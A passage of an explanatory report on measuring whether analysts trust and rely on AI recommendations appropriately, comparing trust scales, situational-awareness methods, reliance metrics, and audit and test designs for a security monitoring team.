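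| | Face matching, fuller version | Face matching, barer version | Document tool, fuller version | Document tool, barer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust, Jian's scale | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Trust, another questionnaire | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | Report score 2.82 | Report score 3.33 |

People who rated a tool higher on the scorecard also tended to report more trust in it. Among the officers, scorecard totals accounted for 31% of the variation in scores on Jian's scale. But performance did not differ significantly between versions of either tool, and officers who used the fuller version took about two seconds longer on each pair.

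Both versions of the face-matching tool used the same algorithm, which was right about 60% of the time on difficult pairs, over 95% on easy ones, and roughly 78% overall. The officers therefore did about as well as the AI would have done alone. The fuller version raised their trust, and they rated its accuracy higher (2.82 compared with 2.42), even though its answers were no more accurate.

The link between scorecard and trust is also weaker evidence than it looks. The same people completed both sets of questions after the task, so a good overall impression of the tool could have raised both scores. Each scorecard question came with a description of the relevant feature, which made it easy to see which version deserved more points. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether trust matched the tools' performance.

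For face matching, the difference in trust between versions was statistically significant on Jian's scale but not on the other questionnaire. Salehi and colleagues suggest that the mix of positive and negative statements in Jian's scale may explain this. But the differences were 0.44 and 0.26 points, close enough that both questionnaires may have measured the same modest effect.

The scorecard is useful as a list of what a tool should disclose, but a high total doesn't show that analysts should trust the tool more or will use it better.

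### Measuring situational awareness

Researchers often measure an analyst's situational awareness separately from her trust, because even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't show whether she knows enough to question the AI.

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation without warning and hide the displays. They then ask questions such as which ship has stopped broadcasting and where it will be in ten minutes, and score the answers against the simulation. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible. The analyst first signals that she is ready for a question. The time she takes to signal indicates her workload, and the time she then takes to answer indicates her awareness. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness,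 usually after the task.

| Method | How it disturbs time-pressured work | What it misses about shared awareness |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Stops the clock and gives people a rest | Facts that a team member could find at once but has not memorised |
| SPAM | Adds another task, and may direct attention to what the question is about | Whether colleagues had the same picture at the same moment, since each answers when ready |
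| SART | Hardly at all, if people answer afterwards | Whether people who feel well informed have the same picture, or a correct one |

Researchers can freeze a simulator to ask questions, but they can't pause a real attack. A pause also removes some of the time pressure they want to study, and people who expect questions may start memorising details. Endsley's later review found little sign that freezes alter performance and more problems with questions asked while the task continues, although she was assessing her own method.

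With SPAM, an analyst is most likely to answer a question late or miss it when she is busiest. If researchers exclude missed questions, they lose data from the moments when her awareness was probably worst. The question can also improve the awareness it is meant to measure, because an analyst who has forgotten about a cargo ship will look for it when asked where it is.

SART combines ratings of how well a person understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention she had to give:

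awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose an analyst rates her understanding at 6, the demand at 3 and her supply of attention at 5, for a score of 8. On a busier shift she understands the situation just as well but rates the demand at 7, and her score falls to 4. Time pressure lowers the score even if her understanding is equally accurate. An analyst who misunderstands the situation but is confident that she understands it could also score 8.

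All three methods were designed for individuals, and averaging individual scores doesn't measure what a team shares. If two analysts each answer seven out of ten questions correctly, they may have anywhere from four to seven correct answers in common. Researchers have to compare their answers question by question, using only questions about facts that both analysts need for their jobs.

An AI can't meaningfully rate its own awareness on SART, but during a freeze researchers can compare its forecast with the analyst's. They can also ask the analyst what the AI has concluded and which evidence it lacks. An analyst who knows exactly where a ship is, but not that the AI's last image of it is 40 minutes old, would score well on the usual questions and still have little reason to doubt the AI's outdated conclusion.

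## How can one tell whether reliance was appropriate?

To find out whether an analyst followed the right recommendations, someone has to compare her decisions with what was actually true. Measures of trust and awareness do not show this. Neither does how often she agrees with the AI, although that is easier to collect because software can log it automatically.

Suppose two analysts, Nora and Paul, each judge whether the same 100 alerts are attacks or harmless. The AI is right about 80 of them, and each analyst agrees with it 80 times.

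| | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 78 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 2.5% | 20% |
| Over-reliance rate | 10% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 96 | 68 |

Paul followed 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, so he shows no sign that he can tell them apart. He would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting everything. A manager who saw only the agreement rate would think he and Nora were equally good.

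Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that researchers often conflate how much people rely on an AI with how good their decisions are. The journal version, *AI Reliance & Decision Quality*, works out how far the two can diverge. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and an analyst who agrees with it 80% of the time, her accuracy can be anything from 60% to 100%. If she agrees with it less than 60% of the time, she is certain to be less accurate than the AI. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, that limit is 98%, so an analyst who overrides more than one recommendation in 50 must lower the overall accuracy. (She may still be right to do so if a missed attack is much worse than a false escalation.)

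Accuracy alone can mislead too. If Paul agreed with the AI 90% of the time but still couldn't tell good advice from bad, his accuracy would rise from 68% to 74%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) seems to show a similar effect. Explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people corrected the AI's errors 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the higher score did not come from catching more errors.

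The journal paper by Schoeffer and colleagues also proposes a score for the quality of reliance, from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given level of agreement with the AI to 1 for the best. Nora would score 0.9 and Paul 0.2. The score is useful only for comparing people who agree with the AI about equally often. If Paul tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each recommendation, his score would rise to 0.5 while his accuracy fell to 50%.

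Researchers can avoid these problems by reporting both over-reliance and under-reliance rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers whose experiments measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. If a study reports only over-reliance, a display that makes people reject more advice, good or bad, can look like an improvement.

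### Weight of advice

Some recommendations are numbers rather than verdicts. For these, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst estimates that an intruder has reached 40 computers. The AI's estimate is 60, and she revises hers to 54. Her weight of advice is (54 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.7, meaning she moved 70% of the way toward the AI's estimate.

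Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure with pathologists and describe several ways it fails. If an analyst's first estimate matches the AI's, the formula divides by zero. The result is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. Small disagreements can also produce absurd values. For example, an analyst who starts at 59, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 62 has a weight of 3.

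Researchers often change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can hide strong reactions. Another version of the formula always gives a result between 0 and 1 but ignores direction. If an analyst's first estimate was 40 and the AI advised 60, raising the estimate to 45 or lowering it to 30 would give the same score of 0.25, although only the first change is towards the AI's advice.

There is also no ideal weight to give advice that applies to everyone. Rosbach and colleagues write that moving halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice would generally be rational, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way. But halfway makes sense only if the person and the adviser are about equally accurate, so an expert with a poor AI should move less.

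Most importantly, the weight of advice measures how much an analyst relied on the AI but not whether she should have, because the formula does not include the correct answer. If the intruder reached 60 computers, the analyst with a weight of 0.7 reduced her error from 20 to 6. If the intruder reached 40, her first estimate was right and the AI's advice led her to miss by 14.

### What the analyst would have decided alone

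Paul's 80% over-reliance rate has at least two possible explanations. The AI may have talked him out of correct answers, or he may have made the same mistakes on his own. To distinguish these, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's. They then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

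relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start are left out, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person was relying on.

Suppose Paul was initially right about 14 of the 20 alerts that the AI got wrong, but kept only four of those answers. His relative self-reliance is 4/14, or 29%, and the AI led him to abandon ten correct answers. Now suppose he was initially right about only four of the 20 and kept all four. His relative self-reliance is 100%, although his over-reliance rate is still 80%. In that case, a better display of the AI's uncertainty would probably help him less than training or another source of evidence.

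Schemmer and colleagues tested these measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each participant saw 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. Some participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that influenced the AI's classification.

| | No explanation | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
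| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The explanation increased relative AI reliance (*p* = 0.05) without significantly changing relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% relative self-reliance without an explanation as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well. But those people switched to right advice in 29.6% of cases and to wrong advice in 28.1%, so they hardly distinguished between the two. High relative self-reliance can therefore come from rarely changing one's answer, and high relative AI reliance from usually accepting advice.

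The two rates can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations without them, but less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. A researcher who reported only one of these results could have recommended examples or warned against them, depending on which result it was.

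Asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation has its own drawbacks. Of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure, but Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many people at work never make a separate decision first. People who do answer first may also anchor on that answer and resist advice they would otherwise have accepted. An analyst who has to answer first is therefore doing a slightly different job from the one the organisation wants to evaluate.

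### Too much reliance or reliance on the wrong cases

Someone can side with the AI too often, or side with it about the right number of times but on the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the losses from these two errors. They consider only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the two answers.

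Suppose an analyst and an AI disagree about 40 alerts. The AI is right about 30 and the analyst about 10, and we assume the evidence is good enough for an ideal decision-maker to tell which are which. The analyst sides with the AI in 34 cases, 26 where it is right and 8 where it is wrong.

| | Sides with the AI | Correct decisions out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal choices | 30 times | 40 |
| Best possible when siding with the AI 34 times | 34 times | 36 |
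| The analyst | 34 times | 28 |
| Always following the AI | 40 times | 30 |

The analyst makes 12 fewer correct decisions than the ideal. Guo and colleagues call four of these reliance loss, because anyone who sides with the AI 34 times must get at least four cases wrong. The other eight are discrimination loss, which comes from siding with the AI in the wrong cases. Persuading her to trust the AI a little less would recover at most four decisions.

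Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people sided with the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this worsened their results very little. Nearly all the loss came from siding with it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, rather than to adjust their overall trust.

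The size of these losses depends on how good the ideal decision-maker is. For their main results, Guo and colleagues calculated the ideal from the same cases it had to judge, which makes it unrealistically good and can exaggerate people's losses. They report that a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions.

The method can also show that an experiment was a poor test. In another reanalysed study, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal choices about when to follow it barely improved on always following it. An organisation could check for this before it begins months of work to improve its analysts' calibration.

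The method counts payoffs rather than errors, so it accounts for some errors being worse than others. By this measure, the analyst in the earlier example who rightly escalated alerts with an 8% chance of being real would lose nothing if no better decision was possible.

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a simpler measure, the reward that a team loses through miscalibrated trust:

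reward lost = reward from the best decisions − reward from the actual decisions

With one point for each correct decision, Nora lost 4 points and Paul lost 32. If a missed attack instead loses 100 points and a false escalation loses 1, Nora's four errors could have lost her between 4 and 400 points.

The name overstates what the formula measures, because the formula counts every loss, whatever caused it. If a login turned out to be an attack, the loss counts as miscalibration even if all the evidence available to Nora suggested that the login was harmless and doubting the AI would have been unreasonable. Henrique and Santos also treat reliance as a stand-in for trust, so the measure cannot distinguish an analyst who trusts the AI too much from one who had no time to check. The total also grows with the number of decisions, so comparing two analysts requires dividing each analyst's total by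 the number of cases they handled.

Henrique and Santos also trained a program to predict whose opinion to follow in each case. On data from three earlier studies, following its choices would have increased rewards by 10% to 38%. They have not yet tested whether people would accept its suggestions.

These measures need different information.

| Measure | First judgement | Ground truth | Costs of errors |
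|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | No | No | No |
| Weight of advice | Yes | No | No |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance rates | No | Yes | No |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward lost | No | Yes | Yes |

The two measures that work without ground truth are the two that cannot show whether reliance was appropriate.

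### The missing truth about dismissed alerts

A security centre usually learns whether an alert was a real threat only if someone investigates it, and analysts seldom investigate alerts they have dismissed. The centre therefore often can't tell when analysts relied too much on the AI by accepting a wrong recommendation to dismiss an alert.

Suppose the AI wrongly marks 20 attacks as harmless in a month. An analyst questions five of these verdicts and escalates the alerts, and her senior colleagues confirm that they are attacks. She accepts the other 15 verdicts and closes the alerts. The centre's records list only the five escalated verdicts as wrong, and she rejected all of them, so her over-reliance rate appears to be 0%. The true rate is 75%, because she accepted 15 of the 20 wrong verdicts.

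Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because people's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in bail hearings. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released without paying.

Even with perfect records, errors may be too rare to judge one analyst quickly. Suppose she gets 500 recommendations a week and 1% are wrong, which gives five chances a week to over-rely. To estimate her over-reliance rate within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, an evaluator who has no idea what the rate is needs about

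1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 wrong recommendations

That would take about 19 weeks. By then, the vendor may have updated the AI, or attackers may have changed their methods, and either change would make the estimate out of date. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends continuous rather than one-time testing because developers update AI systems regularly.

Pooling the results of ten analysts would cut the time to about two weeks, but an average could hide one analyst who accepts everything.

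### Four ways to find the errors

A centre can audit closed alerts, plant test cases, run simulations or withhold the AI's advice in some cases. We have little direct evidence of how well audits and planted test cases work in security centres, so the arguments for and against them are based mostly on arithmetic and on experiments with people.

In a random audit, an experienced reviewer investigates a random sample of closed alerts without seeing what the AI or the analyst decided. This is the most direct way to learn how many attacks are missed in ordinary work. But when only 1% of recommendations are wrong, finding 96 wrong ones takes about 9,600 audits, or 1,600 hours at ten minutes each. Audits are therefore better for estimating a whole team's misses than for scoring one person. Even if reviewers find no attacks in 300 random audits, as many as 1% of closed alerts could still be attacks.

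Reviewers can find more errors by sampling more heavily from the kinds of alert on which the AI is weak, but they then need to correct for this when they estimate the overall error rate. Reviewers can also be wrong, because an attacker with stolen credentials who fooled the AI and the analyst may fool them too, and some of the logs may no longer exist.

A centre can plant staged alerts in the live queue and give some of them a wrong AI verdict. Because it already knows the correct verdicts, it can measure over-reliance under the real workload. In Bono's phishing trial, two of each analyst's 25 emails similarly carried false verdicts.

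Planting cases changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Five planted errors a week would double the number an analyst normally meets, and collecting 96 would still take 19 weeks. Ten a week would halve that time but triple the number of errors she meets, which may make her more suspicious. She may also learn to recognise staged alerts, or dismiss a real attack because she thinks it is a test. Designers can plant only the errors they can imagine, so the planted cases may not include the AI's worst real errors.

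The centre also needs someone ready to intervene, or an analyst might lock a real employee out of an account because of an invented attack. Telling analysts that tests occur, but not when, would be fairer and probably safer.

In a simulation, analysts work through past incidents away from the live queue. The centre can ask for their judgement before showing them the AI's recommendation, vary the time available and include as many wrong recommendations as it needs. Simulations take analysts off their shifts, though, and analysts may behave differently when no intruder can do any harm.

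The length of the session may also matter. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that the long series of tasks common in experiments made people complacent. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose the occupation of the person described, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They divided the tasks into ten blocks, each with one wrong prediction, to track over-reliance as the series went on.

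Among people who did all the tasks in one sitting, the fitted over-reliance rate rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. Participants also spent less time on each task as they went along. This suggests that a long experiment can produce more over-reliance than a short one.

The cause is uncertain. Another group did one block at a time, at least an hour apart. Zhang and colleagues expected these people to over-rely less, but they did not. Over-reliance rose during the series among those who saw explanations and fell slightly among those who did not. The short sessions may have failed to help because participants found ten of them annoying, or people may come to trust an AI more as they use it. The trends are also imprecise, with only 47 people and one wrong prediction per block.

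If analysts' over-reliance rises during a long series of alerts, the rise is not necessarily an artefact of the test. A shift with 200 alerts is also a long series, so a simulation that stopped after ten alerts might underestimate how much analysts over-rely by the end of a shift. Testing them both early and late in a shift would be better.

The centre can hide the AI's recommendation on randomly chosen cases and compare the results. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, giving the judge an algorithm's risk assessment and recommendation in some hearings but not others. In roughly 1,900 cases, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 75% of the time when the judge had. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and following the algorithm alone would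 generally have been worse.

Random assignment gets around much of the problem of not knowing which alerts were real attacks. Suppose a centre randomly splits 10,000 alerts into two equal groups. Analysts who see the AI's verdicts escalate 14 real attacks, and those who don't escalate 18. Both groups should contain about the same number of attacks, so analysts with the AI probably missed about four more, although nobody knows how many either group missed in total. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this kind of comparison can measure differences in error rates even when the error rates themselves are unknowable.

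The comparison needs many cases when attacks are rare. A gap of 14 to 18 could easily be due to chance. The centre has to keep all the alerts from one intrusion in the same group, or what an analyst learns from the AI on one alert will affect how she handles the next. If the AI is good, withholding it slows the work and may let attacks through. Analysts who are used to its help may do worse without it than they did before it arrived, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. The method shows whether the AI helps the team, but not which analysts rely on it badly.

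### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

All these methods assume that a recommendation is right or wrong and that the analyst must work out which. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this aim is too narrow for human-AI alignment, which should involve people and AI systems working out together what they are uncertain about.

In one hypothetical case, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly tells her that the left path is shorter and recommends it. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and is injured. Her trust in the AI was justified, but the length of the path was not the most important question. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

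Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction between small-world problems, in which people know the options and possible outcomes, and large-world problems, in which they do not. Calibration suits small-world problems. In a large-world problem, there may be no correct answer to compare the AI's advice with. People may also still be forming their goals, and the AI may influence those goals, which changes the standard for judging its advice. Besides deciding whether to trust the AI, a person can gather more information, take a small reversible step or redefine the problem. Benk and Sokol propose that AI should help people choose a strategy and structure the decision, as well as recommend an option.

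Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs more than a better mathematical definition, such as the one Guo and colleagues provide, because this kind of decision theory works only once someone has settled what the options are and how much each outcome matters.

Large decisions usually depend on smaller questions that do have answers. Whether to board a Chinese ship is a large-world problem that involves diplomacy and the risk of war, but it can depend on whether the ship's manifest lists nuclear components, which is a question of fact. The chatbot's wrong answer to that question nearly caused the boarding, and careful thought about goals and strategies would not have made the answer safe to trust. If an AI helped to frame the decision, for example by suggesting which options to consider, people would still have to judge when to rely on its advice.

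This reply leaves much of the argument unanswered. Nobody can calculate an over-reliance rate for advice about which goals to pursue, so an organisation that evaluates only what it can score may overlook its worst mistakes. But Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is valuable for well-defined problems, and deciding whether a login is malicious is fairly close to one. Calibration is therefore a reasonable aim for alert triage, though good decisions with AI require more than calibration.

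### An evaluation for one monitoring team

Suppose a team's ten analysts each receive 500 recommendations a week, about 1% of them wrong. A twelve-week evaluation could combine the four methods so that each offsets some of the others' weaknesses.

| What the team does | Amount in 12 weeks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replays past incidents and asks for an answer before showing the AI's | 40 cases per analyst, in short blocks early and late in shifts | Whether the AI talks analysts out of right answers |
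| Plants staged alerts in the queue | 24 with wrong verdicts and 24 with right ones per analyst | Over-reliance and under-reliance during real work |
| Audits closed alerts | 600, chosen at random | How often attacks slip through |
| Hides the AI's verdict | A random 10% of incidents | Time saved and attacks found with the AI |

Before starting, managers should write down how much worse a missed attack is than a false escalation for each main type of alert. They should also use past incidents to check whether analysts can outperform the AI on the cases where it is weakest. If the analysts can't, the team needs better evidence or training more than it needs better-calibrated trust.

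The planted alerts would provide 240 wrong verdicts across the team, enough to estimate its over-reliance rate within about six percentage points if the results were independent. Each analyst would see only 24 wrong verdicts, so an individual estimate would have a margin of about 20 points. That estimate could identify someone who accepts nearly everything, but it would be too imprecise for ranking colleagues. Using the scores for discipline would encourage analysts to check every alert during the evaluation and return to their old habits afterwards.

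The planted cases should be spread across busy and quiet periods, and the software should record the queue length at each decision. The team could then see whether analysts accept more wrong verdicts when rushed, and should report results separately for each alert type with enough cases.

The comparison with hidden verdicts will show clearly how much time the AI saves, but it may not show whether the AI helps to catch attacks. If one alert in 500 is a real attack, the 6,000 or so alerts without a verdict would contain only about 12 attacks. If losing the AI's help on alerts that involve administrators' accounts would be too dangerous, the team should exclude those alerts from the comparison and limit its conclusions to the rest.

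Managers should decide in advance how they will use the results. For example, if the team follows more than a fifth of the AI's wrong "harmless" verdicts on one type of alert, managers might require a second analyst to look at the original logs for alerts of that type. The team can repeat the planted alerts and a smaller set of audits after each major update to the AI, because an analyst who learned where the old version failed may doubt the new version in the wrong cases.
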